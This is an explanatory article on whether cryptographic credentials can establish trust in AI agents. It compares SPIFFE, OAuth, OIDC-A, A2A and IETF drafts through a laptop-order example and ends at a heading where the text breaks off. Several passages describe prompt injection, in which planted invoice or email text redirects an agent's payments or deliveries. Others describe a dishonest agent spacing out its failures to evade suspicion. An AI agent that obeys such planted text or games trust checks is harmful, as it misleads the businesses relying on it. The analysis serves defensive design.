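# Credentials and conduct: whether trust in AI agents can rest on cryptographic identity alone

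## What is the difference between identifying an agent and trusting it?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as calling a tool, making a payment or instructing another agent. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it, and its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The two are often the same company. Questions of identity arise mainly when an agent contacts a stranger's systems and the stranger has to decide whether to do what it asks. Few arise inside the operator's own systems, because the operator knows what it installed.

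Computer security has good tools for part of that decision. Certificates, login tokens and signed messages let a service check which program is calling and what someone has permitted it to do. Engineers designed these tools for people using browsers and for programs with fixed behaviour. Such programs make it easy to overlook how little the tools establish. A bank that knows which version of a payroll program is calling also knows roughly what the program will do, because it does the same thing every month.

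A service can know exactly which language-model agent is calling and still not know what it will do. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (the body behind the OpenID login standards), South (2025) attributes much of the difference from ordinary software to the instructions agents receive. Ordinary software acts on clicks and form entries, which clearly record what the user wanted, while an agent may have to interpret a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice accompanied by a voice command. The same agent can also act differently on the same input.

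Many organisations do not yet identify their agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys (in effect, passwords for programs), and others let them use human staff's credentials.

### An order for ten laptops

Suppose a buyer's purchasing agent contacts a supplier's agent and orders ten laptops for 10,000 dollars, with payment due thirty days after delivery. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar purchase, in which the buyer's agent finds the merchant's agent, the two check each other's identities, the merchant's agent checks its stock, and the buyer's agent pays within a set limit. In the laptop order, the supplier is the relying party, which must decide whether to accept the request. It wants to know who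 is making the request, what the requester is allowed to do, and what the requester will actually do.

A digital signature helps the supplier check who sent an order. The purchasing agent holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. To sign the order, it runs the text and the private key through a formula that produces a short string, the signature. The supplier runs the text, the signature and the public key through a second formula that returns only yes or no. A yes means that the signer held the private key and that nobody has altered the order since. If someone changes ten laptops to eleven, the check fails. Computing the private key from the public one is infeasible. A thief could still copy a genuine order and send it again, so in the stronger schemes that Otsuka and colleagues describe, the agent creates a new signature for each request,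 which also covers the time and a number that it uses only once.

A key is only a number, so the supplier needs some reason to connect it with the buyer. A credential, which is a signed statement about an agent that a relying party can check, provides that reason. Most commonly, an issuer the supplier already trusts signs a certificate linking the public key to the buyer's purchasing agent. The agent presents the certificate with the order, and the supplier verifies the issuer's signature and checks that the issuer has not withdrawn the certificate. Checking that a caller is the one its credential names is called authentication. Keys prove possession, as Lin and colleagues point out, but they do not show which human is operating the agent or whether the program using the key is the one its owner installed.

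Authorisation means deciding which actions the caller may take. The buyer might sign a permission for its agent to order up to 15,000 dollars of computer equipment until the end of the month. Passing on a limited permission in this way is called delegation. For South, the service's central question is whether this agent may perform this action, on behalf of this entity, at this time. Governments are some way from answering it, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, a trade-press account of a World Bank webinar in November 2026. Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the bank, rated existing public systems strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing whom an agent acts for, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. A check that a specific action falls within an agent's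 authority is still "to be built".

Suppose the supplier has good answers on both counts. The agent might still order the wrong model, place an order when its principal wanted none, or request delivery to an address that a thief planted in an email the agent had read. The last case is an example of prompt injection, in which text placed in an agent's input makes it follow someone else's instructions. Every signature on these orders would be valid, and each order could fall within the spending limit. Authentication establishes who is "on the wire", as Otsuka and colleagues put it, but not what that party will do next.

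### Four meanings of "an agent's identity"

Even the question of who is calling is ambiguous, because "identity" can mean different things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four meanings, illustrated below with the laptop order.

| Meaning | What it picks out | Typical artefact | In the laptop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, their architecture and their origin | A model card, or a hash (digital fingerprint) of the weights | The language model, which many unrelated agents may share |
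| Configured agent | The model with its standing instructions, persona and tools | An agent card, or a hash of the instructions | That model set up to buy equipment for this buyer |
| Running process | One execution on one machine | A short-lived certificate | The process that sent this particular order |
| Delegated permission | Authority that comes from a person or organisation | An access token | The buyer's leave to spend up to 15,000 dollars |

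Proving one of these does not prove another. Two companies that run the same weights share a model identity, even if their agents behave very differently. One configured agent may run as thousands of processes at once. A certificate for a process "authenticates the container and not the content", so the supplier that verifies it learns nothing about the model inside unless another credential covers the model. Delegated permission differs from the others because a model, a configured agent or a process can each carry it.

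Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related weaknesses in the configured agent. Attackers can inject text that overrides its instructions, steal its credentials or misuse its tools, all without changing the model. Some designers therefore want the relying party to be able to inspect more of the agent. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) requires that another organisation be able to check both the model and the prompt actually running, because behaviour depends on both. This is a reasonable requirement, but knowing which model and prompt are running is not enough to predict how the agent will behave.

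### Trust as a decision under uncertainty

For the supplier, trust means deciding to accept an order that may turn out badly. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) studies trust as this kind of decision. It follows experimental economics in inferring trust from choices that risk a loss rather than from questionnaires, and it measures how much an agent trusts its partner by how much the agent cuts back on verifying that partner.

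The decision has a simple arithmetic. Let G be the supplier's gain if the purchasing agent behaves well, L the loss if it does not, and p the probability that it behaves well. Accepting is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, and refusing is worth nothing. Accepting is therefore the better choice when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

Suppose the laptops cost the supplier 9,990 dollars and sell for 10,000. A good order earns the supplier 10 dollars, while a bad one, where it ships the goods and is never paid, loses it 9,990. For a sale on credit like this one, the threshold is cost divided by price, or 0.999, so the supplier should accept only if it expects fewer than one bad order in a thousand. A larger margin lowers the threshold considerably. If the laptops cost 8,000 dollars, any p above 0.8 would be enough. The formula assumes that the supplier is indifferent to risk and has no better use for the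 stock. A small firm that one such loss would bankrupt should set a higher threshold.

A credential helps with this decision only to the extent that it raises p or lowers L. In an invented example, 2 in every 100 callers who claim to be the buyer's agent are impostors, who never pay, and the genuine agent places a bad order once in 200. Without any check, p is 0.98 × 0.995, or about 0.975. Perfect authentication removes the impostors and raises p to 0.995, which is still short of 0.999. Better cryptography cannot close the remaining gap, because it comes from the genuine agent's own errors.

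The supplier could instead reduce L. If the certificate leads to a company from which the supplier can reliably recover 9,000 dollars of the loss, L drops to 990, the threshold drops to 0.99, and the order is worth taking at p = 0.995. The certificate helps make that recovery possible, but the buyer must also be solvent and the claim enforceable.

### Credentials that name and credentials that report

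A certificate that links a key to a company does not contain the figure of one bad order in 200, but a different signed statement could. A testing laboratory might run the purchasing agent through 5,000 simulated orders, count the bad ones and sign the result. The supplier would verify the laboratory's signature exactly as it verifies a certificate issuer's, but the signed content would be behavioural evidence, meaning observations of what an agent has done. The signature shows who reported the result and that nobody has changed it since, while the value of the result depends on the tests.

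*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction. Its "identity binding" links an agent or its actions to a legal entity such as a person or a corporation, while "certification" would give assurance about an agent's behaviour and properties. An agent ID, in this scheme, could contain both, which is one reason people confuse the two. The distinction differs slightly from the one here because certification also covers an agent's set-up, such as which tools it can reach.

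A signature also does not show that an operator's claims about its agent are true. Under A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, operators publish signed "agent cards" describing what their own agents can do. Otsuka and colleagues note that no third party vouches for the conduct the cards describe.

The question of whether trust can rest on credentials alone therefore concerns only credentials that name an agent or state its permissions. If signed test results also counted as credentials, the answer could be yes almost by definition, and all the difficulty would lie in the tests.

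### Three positions

Some hold that identity is enough for trust if someone is accountable for the agent. Lin and colleagues argue that binding each agent to a specific human or organisation is the only workable arrangement for now, because an AI system has no legal standing and the law of agency attributes its actions to its principal. Chan and colleagues do not claim that identity is enough, but they give a good reason for thinking so. People are more willing to deal with an agent tied to a legal entity because they can seek redress, much as passengers accept rides from strangers whose identity a company has verified.

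*The Agent Economy* (2026) goes further, arguing that because an agent cannot feel shame, go to prison or pay a fine in any meaningful way, its cryptographic identity is "its only anchor for accountability". It leaves enforcement to smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that carry out agreed terms automatically). Lin and colleagues, by contrast, want a liable human at the end of the chain. They also want proof that the registered program is the one running, so even they do not rely on identity alone. In the supplier's arithmetic, tying accountability to identity mainly affects L, and the case for it is most convincing where money can make good the loss.

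A more cautious view is that identity is necessary but insufficient. Otsuka and colleagues say almost exactly this about valid credentials, because an agent that an attacker hijacks mid-task still passes every cryptographic check. In the webinar that Biometric Update covered, William Zhang of the World Bank compared running a multi-agent system to hosting a party for teenagers. The host checks who they are at the door but still has to watch what they do inside, individually and as a group.

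The threshold raises some doubt about both halves of this view. When the laptops cost 8,000 dollars, the supplier should accept even an unauthenticated caller at p = 0.975, so that one order required neither proof of identity nor anything further. But p would probably soon fall once impostors learned that this supplier never checks, so the case for checking identity depends on how the policy performs over many orders.

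The remaining position gives an agent's conduct more weight than its identity. The supplier wants to be paid, and a pseudonymous agent with ten thousand trouble-free orders may be more likely to pay than a newcomer with an impeccable certificate. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) provides some of the basis for this position by treating authentication, authorisation, measuring a system's behavioural characteristics and checking particular outputs as separate tasks, though it does not rank conduct above identity.

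An agent can stage its conduct. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers open environments, where the relying party does not know the agent directly and no shared agreement binds the principals. The relying party can then only make inferences from behaviour, and such inference is "easily manipulated". *Trust Between AI Agents* gives a reason to take this seriously when the relying party is itself an agent. Its agents were far less suspicious of a partner after two failures spread apart than after two in a row, even though the spread failures were the more recent evidence, so a dishonest partner could presumably learn to reduce suspicion by spacing out its failures.

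### The ITU focus group

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, has based a standards effort on this distinction. On 9 July 2026 it announced a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI. ITU (2026) distinguishes identity systems, which establish who is acting, from trustworthiness, which concerns whether that actor is reliable. In the group's terms of reference, the ITU states that "identity alone is insufficient" and that the core question becomes "whether, and under what conditions, that entity should be trusted to act". It treats trust as something to re-evaluate continuously, based on behaviour, context, delegation and compliance with policy.

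That places the ITU with those who think identity is necessary but insufficient. It has not yet settled how to measure what else trust requires. Its examples of work that participants could propose include a framework for how trust begins, degrades and ends, with the evidence required at each stage, and a data model for "behavioural trust signals" such as departures from an agent's normal behaviour. The group's terms exclude AI governance and the agent protocols themselves. The group scheduled its first in-person meeting for 30 November and 1 December 2026 in Paris. It issues no binding standards, as Biometric Update explains, and will hand its reports to the ITU's security study group or to other standards bodies.

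## What do OAuth, OIDC-A, SPIFFE and A2A each prove?

The purchasing agent might use all four protocols in a single laptop order, because they do different jobs. SPIFFE names the running process. OAuth carries permission from the agent's principal, and OIDC-A would add a description of the agent and of everyone who passed that permission along. A2A lets the agent find the supplier's agent and give it work.

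### SPIFFE names a running process

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives programs names that other programs can check. The purchasing agent's name, or SPIFFE ID, might be `spiffe://buyer.example/purchasing/agent`. `buyer.example` is the trust domain, meaning the organisation, department or environment that runs its own issuing authority. The rest is the path, and the SPIFFE specification leaves its meaning to the domain's administrator. The buyer's administrator could assign this path to a language-model agent or to a twenty-line script, and the supplier could not tell from the name which was calling.

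Operators choose their own SPIFFE trust domain names. No registry assigns them, so two operators can choose the same name, and nobody checks that a name belongs to a particular company. Another domain with the buyer's name still cannot impersonate the buyer, because each domain signs with its own keys and the supplier checks documents against the buyer's keys. This works only if the supplier has already learned which keys are the buyer's through some other channel, such as a contract.

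Anyone can type a SPIFFE ID, so the agent also needs a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID). It contains the ID, a signature from the trust domain's authority and usually the agent's public key. An SVID can be a certificate like those websites use, or a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed text made of named fields called claims.

SPIRE, the reference implementation of SPIFFE, decides which process receives which SVID. In the procedure that Otsuka and colleagues describe, the administrator registers a list of required properties for each ID. For the purchasing agent, the list might require a particular service account (an account for a program rather than a person) and a particular image digest (a hash of the packaged software the process started from). When a process asks for its identity, a SPIRE helper program on the same machine looks up the process's actual account, image digest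 and cloud machine. SPIRE issues the SVID only if these match the list, so a rogue program on that machine cannot get the agent's SVID just by asking. When the agent then connects to the supplier's service, each side presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.

A valid SVID shows the supplier that the buyer's authority recently gave this name to the process now calling. It does not show which properties the process had to match, because the issuer keeps that list. One administrator may require a particular image digest, while another accepts any program running under the right account. The digest also covers only what is in the package. Many agents call a model on someone else's servers or load their instructions at startup, and the model or instructions can change while the digest stays the same.

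Some SVIDs can carry extra claims. If the buyer's authority added one that read `reliable: true`, it would raise all four concerns that SPIFFE's security considerations list about any statement in an SVID.

A statement can be true when the authority signs it but false by the time the supplier reads it. A process's region rarely changes during the life of an SVID. Roles and access policies change more often, and a correction takes full effect only when every SVID with the old statement has expired. An agent's reliability can change within minutes, for example when it reads a malicious email.

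A claim's scope also matters. An authority should make statements only about things under its control, and readers should interpret them as applying to that authority's domain. An "admin" in the buyer's domain is not an admin in the supplier's, and an agent that the buyer finds reliable for its own purposes may not be reliable for the supplier's. The two companies may also define "reliable" differently. Even if they agree on a definition, it does not extend to a third company that uses the same claim.

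The remaining concern is whether the statement is true. Programs inside one domain can generally believe its authority, because they already depend on it for everything else, but outsiders have less reason to. In SPIFFE's example, two firms share a customer. One firm's SVID may state that the customer approved a request for data, but an intruder who controls that firm could make the same statement about any customer. A firm's word is even weaker evidence when it vouches for its own agent, because it has an interest in the answer. SPIFFE advises operators to include only statements in which they have a very high degree of confidence, which they can have in a process's name but hardly in a forecast of its conduct.

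### OAuth carries a permission

OAuth deals with an older problem, in which a user wants a printing website to fetch private photographs from a photo-sharing site without giving it the password. The example comes from *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), the charter of the OAuth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the Internet's technical standards. In the laptop order, the purchasing agent takes the place of the printing site, and the supplier's ordering service that of the photo site. Suppose the buyer's procurement manager has an account with the supplier, and the supplier runs an authorisation server, which issues permissions for the ordering service.

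The agent generates a long random string and computes its hash. It sends the manager's browser to the authorisation server with the hash and a list of the scopes it wants, which are named permissions such as `orders:create` and `deliveries:book`. The manager logs in, reads the request and approves it, and the server sends the browser back to the agent with a one-time code. To redeem the code, the agent proves its own identity and sends the random string. The server hashes the string and issues an access token if the result matches the hash it received at the start. This precaution, called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE), stops a thief who intercepts the code from redeeming it, because the thief does not know the string.

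The agent then attaches the token to its order. The ordering service checks the token's signature and expiry time, whether it names this service as its audience, and whether its scopes cover placing an order. If these checks pass, the supplier may infer that the manager approved this kind of request and that the approval still holds.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), an IETF draft on applying existing standards to agents, recommends this procedure whenever a person delegates to an agent. The agent can prove its own identity to the OAuth authorisation server with a SPIFFE SVID. The draft also forbids giving the language model access to any credential, so that an attacker's text cannot make the model disclose one. The surrounding program holds the credentials instead, but the model still chooses the requests that the program sends with them.

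### When one agent passes the job to another

Suppose the purchasing agent asks a separate delivery agent to book a delivery slot. It could hand over its own token, but then the supplier could not tell the two agents apart, and the delivery agent would also be able to place orders. Token exchange, which the IETF standard RFC 8693 defines, avoids this. The delivery agent shows the authorisation server its own credential together with the purchasing agent's token, and the server issues a new token. Decoded, with the server addresses shortened, it might look like this:

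```json
{
  "iss": "login.supplier.example",
  "sub": "manager-17",
  "aud": "orders.supplier.example",
  "scope": "deliveries:book",
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791364500,
  "act": {
    "sub": "delivery-agent-3",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent-8" }
  }
}
```

The `iss` claim identifies the server that issued the token, and `aud` identifies the service that should accept it. The `sub` claim identifies the manager, whose authority the agents are using. The outer `act` claim identifies the agent acting now, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. The times are in seconds since the start of 1970, so this token lasts fifteen minutes. Keeping `sub` and `act` separate lets the delivery agent act for the manager without pretending to be the manager.

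The new token permits less than the old one because it lacks `orders:create`. Otsuka and colleagues use the term "scope attenuation" for the rule that each step in a chain of delegation may narrow the permitted actions but never widen them. Token exchange lets the authorisation server apply this rule but does not require it to. The inner `act` claim is only a record, because RFC 8693 requires services to base their decisions on the manager and the current actor.

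Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles one step of delegation well, but that no production-ready standard lets every service along a longer chain trace authority back to the original person. They say this is because no widely deployed token format carries a chain that a service can verify cryptographically, and because services have no common vocabulary for comparing scopes. Without that vocabulary, a program often cannot tell whether one permission is narrower than another.

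### A valid scope and a wanted action

The ordering service can establish that the purchasing agent's token permits a particular order, but the manager cares whether it is an order they would want if someone asked today. With a scope such as `orders:create`, the token may permit an order for ten laptops of any model in the catalogue, delivered to any address. The manager may want only one particular order, or none if they lost their budget yesterday.

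Narrower permissions limit the damage a bad order can do. OAuth has an extension for details such as a maximum amount, so the 15,000-dollar limit need not depend on a vague scope name. But to guarantee that every permitted order is a wanted one, the manager would have to foresee all the circumstances or specify the order down to the model and the address. Specifying that much would leave the agent nothing to choose and save the manager little work.

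This problem was less obvious when the client was a photo-printing site whose code asked for the photographs the user had clicked on. The *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2025), an individual IETF proposal, points out that OAuth assumes the client faithfully represents what the user wants, and that agents undermine this when they devise their own workflows and create further agents. The proposal would tie tokens to a checksum of the agent's prompts, tools and configuration. A service could then detect a changed prompt, but it still could not tell whether an unchanged prompt had led the agent to an order the manager wanted.

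Transaction tokens, which Kasselman and colleagues also recommend, are tied more closely to individual actions. A supplier's ordering service may consist of many smaller services that pass a request among themselves. If they pass along the agent's access token, a thief who finds it in a log could use it for a different order. The supplier can instead exchange the access token for one that covers a single transaction and records details such as the amount, so that nobody can reuse it with a larger sum. This protects an order from alteration once it has arrived, even if the order is for the wrong laptops.

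The most direct way to learn whether the manager wants an order is to ask. In Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), the agent contacts the authorisation server, which sends a prompt to the manager's phone and issues a token only after the manager approves. Kasselman and colleagues insist that approval in the agent's own window does not count as authorisation unless the authorisation server turns it into a verifiable grant. They add that CIBA suits requests the client starts but is a poor fit for confirmations needed halfway through a task. Otsuka and colleagues object that people cannot approve requests as fast as autonomous agents produce them. One tap on a phone seems reasonable for a 10,000-dollar order, but a manager asked to approve thousands of small tool calls would soon stop reading the prompts.

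### OIDC-A describes the agent

OpenID Connect extends OAuth with an ID token, a signed statement about who has logged in. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, September 2025) proposes a version for agents. It is one author's proposal, despite the version number and a subtitle that calls it a "standard extension". Kasselman and colleagues' later guide to existing standards does not use it, and Otsuka and colleagues' comparison of standards does not include it, so a supplier is unlikely to receive an OIDC-A token at present. It is still worth examining because it is meant to put more information about the agent into the credential than SPIFFE or OAuth does.

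Every OIDC-A token must name the type of agent, its model, its provider, the particular instance and the person or agent that most recently delegated authority to it. The model's version is recommended but not required. No standard claim covers the agent's standing instructions. A token should also include a `delegation_purpose`, a line of text such as "buy equipment for the design team".

An optional claim holds the whole chain of delegation. In the laptop order, its first entry would record that the manager gave the purchasing agent `orders:create` and `deliveries:book` at nine o'clock, and its next entry that the purchasing agent gave the delivery agent `deliveries:book` five minutes later. Nagabhushanaradhya requires the relying party to make seven checks:

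1. The entries are in chronological order.
2. The relying party trusts the issuer of each entry.
3. Whoever receives authority in one entry is the one who passes it on in the next.
4. Each entry's scope is a subset of what the giver held.
5. The request respects any constraints in the chain, such as a time limit.
6. The signatures on the entries are valid, if the issuers signed them individually.
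7. The chain satisfies the relying party's own policy, such as a maximum length.

The sixth check applies only if the entries were signed individually. Otherwise, the supplier must rely on the server that signed the whole token for the history. The fourth check is harder to automate than it looks. In the proposal's example, an agent that holds the scopes `email` and `calendar` passes on `calendar:view`, which Nagabhushanaradhya describes as a strict subset. A person can see that viewing a calendar is part of using it, but a program that compares the names would reject the step because `calendar:view` is not on the list. Otsuka and colleagues complain about this lack of a common vocabulary.

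None of the seven checks compares the agent's action with the stated purpose. The chain could still pass if the purchasing agent bought garden furniture "for the design team", as long as the scope covered orders in general.

The recommended `agent_attestation` claim is one of two further claims that bear more closely on trust. It contains signed evidence about the software and platform, or a reference to that evidence. The relying party verifies the signature, compares the measurements with known-good values and checks that the evidence is fresh. This addresses which software is running and makes the claim about the model more credible.

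The optional `agent_trust_level` sounds much more like a judgement of behaviour. It is defined only as "Trust classification of the agent", and the example token gives it the value `verified`. Nagabhushanaradhya lists six standard values for the agent's type, but does not explain which trust levels exist, who assigns them, what evidence they require or when they expire. One issuer might write `verified` after confirming the provider's address, and another after running 5,000 simulated orders. A supplier would need to know which check the issuer had done before letting the value influence a decision.

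Sharif, who has drafted a separate OpenID Connect profile for agents, argues that relying parties cannot adjust access according to an agent's behavioural history or how thoroughly it has been verified, because there is no standard claim for an agent's trust posture. A standard claim would help them exchange this information, but someone would still have to produce it.

### A2A introduces agents to each other

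A2A, which Google originated, handles communication between agents that may have different owners and makers. The latest release of the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is version 1.0.0. An agent that accepts work publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, skills, addresses and authentication requirements. In the laptop order, the supplier's agent publishes the card, so the card helps the purchasing agent assess the supplier more than it helps the supplier assess the purchasing agent. The supplier learns about its caller from the credentials the card requires, such as an OAuth token.

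The purchasing agent looks for the card at `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the supplier's domain. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 0.3 of the protocol changed the file name from `agent.json` on 30 July 2025. Guides often give the older name, as Otsuka and colleagues do. An agent can also get cards from a registry or a fixed configuration. In version 1.0, the card lists the ways to reach the agent in order of preference, and the caller chooses one.

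The operator may sign the card. It first puts the contents in a standard form, with fixed spacing and field order, so that the same contents always produce the same string, and then signs that string. The signature identifies the key that the reader should use and gives the address of the key set that contains it, as the Agentic AI Foundation's guide explains. The purchasing agent needs an independent reason to believe that this address belongs to the supplier, because a forger could sign a false card and direct readers to the forger's own keys.

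If the address is genuine, the signature proves that the supplier published this card, but the contents are still the supplier's own claims about itself. If the card promises dispatch within 24 hours, the signature makes it harder for the supplier to deny in a dispute that it made the promise.

When the purchasing agent sends its request, the supplier's agent can create a task, which is a record with an identifier, a status and any results. The status might change from "submitted" to "working" and then to "completed" or "failed". The supplier's agent sets the status, so "completed" is its own report that it has finished, and A2A doesn't check that report against what arrives at the buyer's office. Someone else could do so by matching many completed tasks with delivery notes, which would provide useful behavioural evidence, and the task identifiers would make the matching easier.

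A2A is meant to let agents from rival makers work together without having to reveal their internal workings. Most companies would probably refuse to connect their agents if they had to disclose their models, prompts or pricing rules. As a result, a purchasing agent sees only messages, task statuses and results, and has to judge the supplier's agent from those.

### The four compared

| Protocol | Subject named | Issuer | Fact proved | Lifetime | Left unproved |
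|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | A running process | The authority of the operator's trust domain | The authority gave this name to a process that met its registered conditions | Short, with an expiry time that the operator sets | Which conditions applied, and what the process will do |
| OAuth | The client program and, where there is one, the user it acts for | An authorisation server | The server granted these scopes for this service | Usually minutes to hours | Whether the user wants this particular action |
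| OIDC-A (proposal) | An agent instance, its model, its provider and its delegator | An authorisation server | The server vouched for these details and for the chain of delegation | Until the token expires, which is 24 hours in the author's example | Whether the agent keeps to its purpose, and what its trust level means |
| A2A | The agent that offers the work | That agent's own operator | If the operator signed the card, who published it and that it is unaltered | Until the operator replaces the card | Whether the agent has the skills listed and uses them honestly |

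Properly set up, SPIFFE and OAuth can keep out nearly all impostors, but they don't reduce the genuine agent's own errors, and their designers mostly didn't intend them to. SPIFFE describes the meanings that administrators give to paths as conventions, "not assertions guaranteed by this specification". Kasselman and colleagues call an agent's overall task its mission and acknowledge that somebody must translate it into particular permissions, but they declare that translation out of scope. Turning "Buy the design team some decent laptops" into `orders:create` therefore happens outside the standards they describe. It would be unfair to criticise SPIFFE or OAuth for failing to predict conduct. The criticism applies better to `agent_trust_level`, because relying parties are meant to depend on the judgement it expresses, and the proposal doesn't explain the basis for that judgement.

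Otsuka and colleagues apply a more demanding test by asking what each standard contributes across an agent's whole life, from issuing credentials to governance. They rate a standard "available" if it is ready for production and "partial" if it has structural gaps. SPIFFE, assessed together with the related IETF work on workload identity, is the only one they rate available. They rate OAuth 2.0 partial because it lacks delegation over several steps and any way to match scopes with an agent's skills. A2A is also partial because its signatures protect only the card's integrity and it has gaps in token lifetime, scope and consent. The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 white paper, which South edited, is rated partial because it relies on CIBA. SAML, an older login standard built around a person's browser session, fails outright.

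These ratings do not measure how much a standard reveals about an agent, and "available" does not mean "sufficient". SPIFFE rates best partly because it is designed to do so little, and Otsuka and colleagues themselves note that it provides identity without authorisation.

### The IETF drafts that combine them

Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, want to combine existing standards rather than invent new ones. They treat an agent as a workload (a running program) that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools. Their framework, the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), takes names and credentials from SPIFFE and from WIMSE, the IETF working group on workload identity, and permissions from OAuth. Block, a payments company, already runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production, according to Otsuka and colleagues.

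AIMS also covers behaviour, in a monitoring layer above authentication and authorisation. Operators must keep tamper-evident logs that record which agent acted, for whom, on what resource and with what decision. If a service receives a warning, for example that someone may have stolen a token, it should reduce the agent's access. It must also enforce any withdrawal of permission without undue delay. Auditors assess compliance by comparing observed behaviour with the operator's policy. The draft leaves both the policy and the criteria for compliance to each deployment, so it sets no standard of good conduct itself.

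Reactions within the IETF were favourable, with reservations. At an IETF meeting in June 2026, Yaron Sheffer gave the work "a definite yes" but thought the draft read like a "shopping list of standards" and left unclear how the WIMSE and OAuth parts would interact. According to the IETF's notes from a WIMSE meeting in July, several participants supported the work, one objected that the draft conflated definitions, and another did not believe that every agent is a workload. The group has since adopted the work. The IETF's record for Kasselman and colleagues' draft, last updated on 9 September 2026, lists it as replaced by a working-group document, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. The group will now develop the text, which the IETF may still change heavily or never publish as a standard.

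Otsuka and colleagues rated AIMS "partial" partly because the security section in its first version read only "TODO Security". That criticism is out of date. By July 2026 the draft had a security section, which mainly refers readers to the security advice in the standards that AIMS combines. The draft still contains little analysis of the risks that arise from combining them.

Several of the components are also unfinished. In July 2026 the IETF listed the WIMSE draft on credential formats as in last call, the group's final round of comments, and the draft on workload identity practices as under review by an area director. The drafts on architecture, identifiers and proof of key possession had not reached either stage. Under its new charter, the OAuth group is to develop ways to authorise agents that act for users across several organisations. It planned to submit OAuth 2.1, a consolidated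 version of the core protocol, and transaction tokens for approval in December 2026.

Many people are working on the same problems. A participant in a June 2026 IETF meeting on OAuth had counted 32 drafts about agents and delegation in six months, seven of them on the mechanics of delegation, and called the number overwhelming. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) explains some of the demand. Existing mechanisms assume one trust domain and a few steps of delegation, whereas agents pass authority to other agents repeatedly and across company boundaries.

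More basically, the relying party often cannot tell one agent from another. A July 2026 IETF draft describes platforms that register a single OAuth `client_id` and run many agents under it. The supplier sees the platform's name on every order, so if one agent repeatedly orders the wrong laptops, the supplier cannot block it without blocking the rest. At the July WIMSE meeting, Karthik Rampalli described a similar problem with sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent directing them, so that all their requests appear to come from that agent. Others replied that existing OAuth techniques and credentials tied to a private key could prevent such sharing.

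Carleton, who works at the AI company Anthropic, proposes in *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026) that platforms give every agent an identifier they never reassign, and that they sign the request the agent uses to obtain its access token. The identifier is opaque, so the supplier learns nothing about the agent from it on first contact. After fifty orders under the same identifier, the supplier would at least know that one agent had placed them all.

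## How do agents with valid credentials come to do harm?

The genuine purchasing agent can pass every check the supplier makes and still cause harm. An attacker can redirect it by planting text for it to read, which is called prompt injection. It can misjudge a situation or pursue a goal that its principal never set. Someone can also change its model or instructions after the issuer has signed its credential. Of these problems, prompt injection has the closest precedent in older software, a fault that programmers encountered decades before language models existed.

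### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A customer destroyed the company's billing records without permission to access them.

Tymshare kept its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The engineers wanted the compiler to record which language features customers used, so they gave it permission to write files in SYSX, which held the statistics file. SYSX also held the billing file. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid, and opened the file, and the compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing records.

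Better authentication would not have helped, because the operating system already knew which program was making the request. In Hardy's view, the fundamental problem was that the compiler had the customer's authority over the customer's files and Tymshare's authority over SYSX, but could not specify which to use for a particular file.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which both identify a file and give permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a name. A customer with no capability for the billing file could not have told the compiler to write to it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities are fundamentally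 different from ordinary access control, not just another way to record the same permissions.

Suppose the buyer lets its purchasing agent pay invoices from the company's account, and a stranger sends an invoice with an instruction for the agent to pay the stranger. The stranger could not move the money without the agent, but the agent follows the instruction and the bank accepts the agent's token.

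| At Tymshare | With the hostile invoice |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The purchasing agent |
| Permission to write in SYSX | Permission to pay from the company's account |
| The customer who ran the compiler | The stranger who sent the invoice |
| The name of the billing file | The text that directs the payment |
| The operating system | The bank |

A stranger can misdirect a language model in more ways than a customer could misdirect Tymshare's compiler. The compiler treated whatever the customer typed only as a file name, so the customer could choose where the output went but could not give the compiler a new job. A language model receives both its principal's instructions and the invoice as text, so the stranger can ask for anything the agent is able to do. This also weakens Tymshare's first remedy. If the agent had to declare whose authority it was using for each payment, the text that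 misdirected the payment could probably misdirect the declaration too.

Capabilities would do better because the manager could give the agent permission to pay only one supplier's account, up to $10,000, and the bank would refuse a payment to the stranger. But if the agent's job includes paying new suppliers, it needs a permission that covers accounts nobody has listed yet.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

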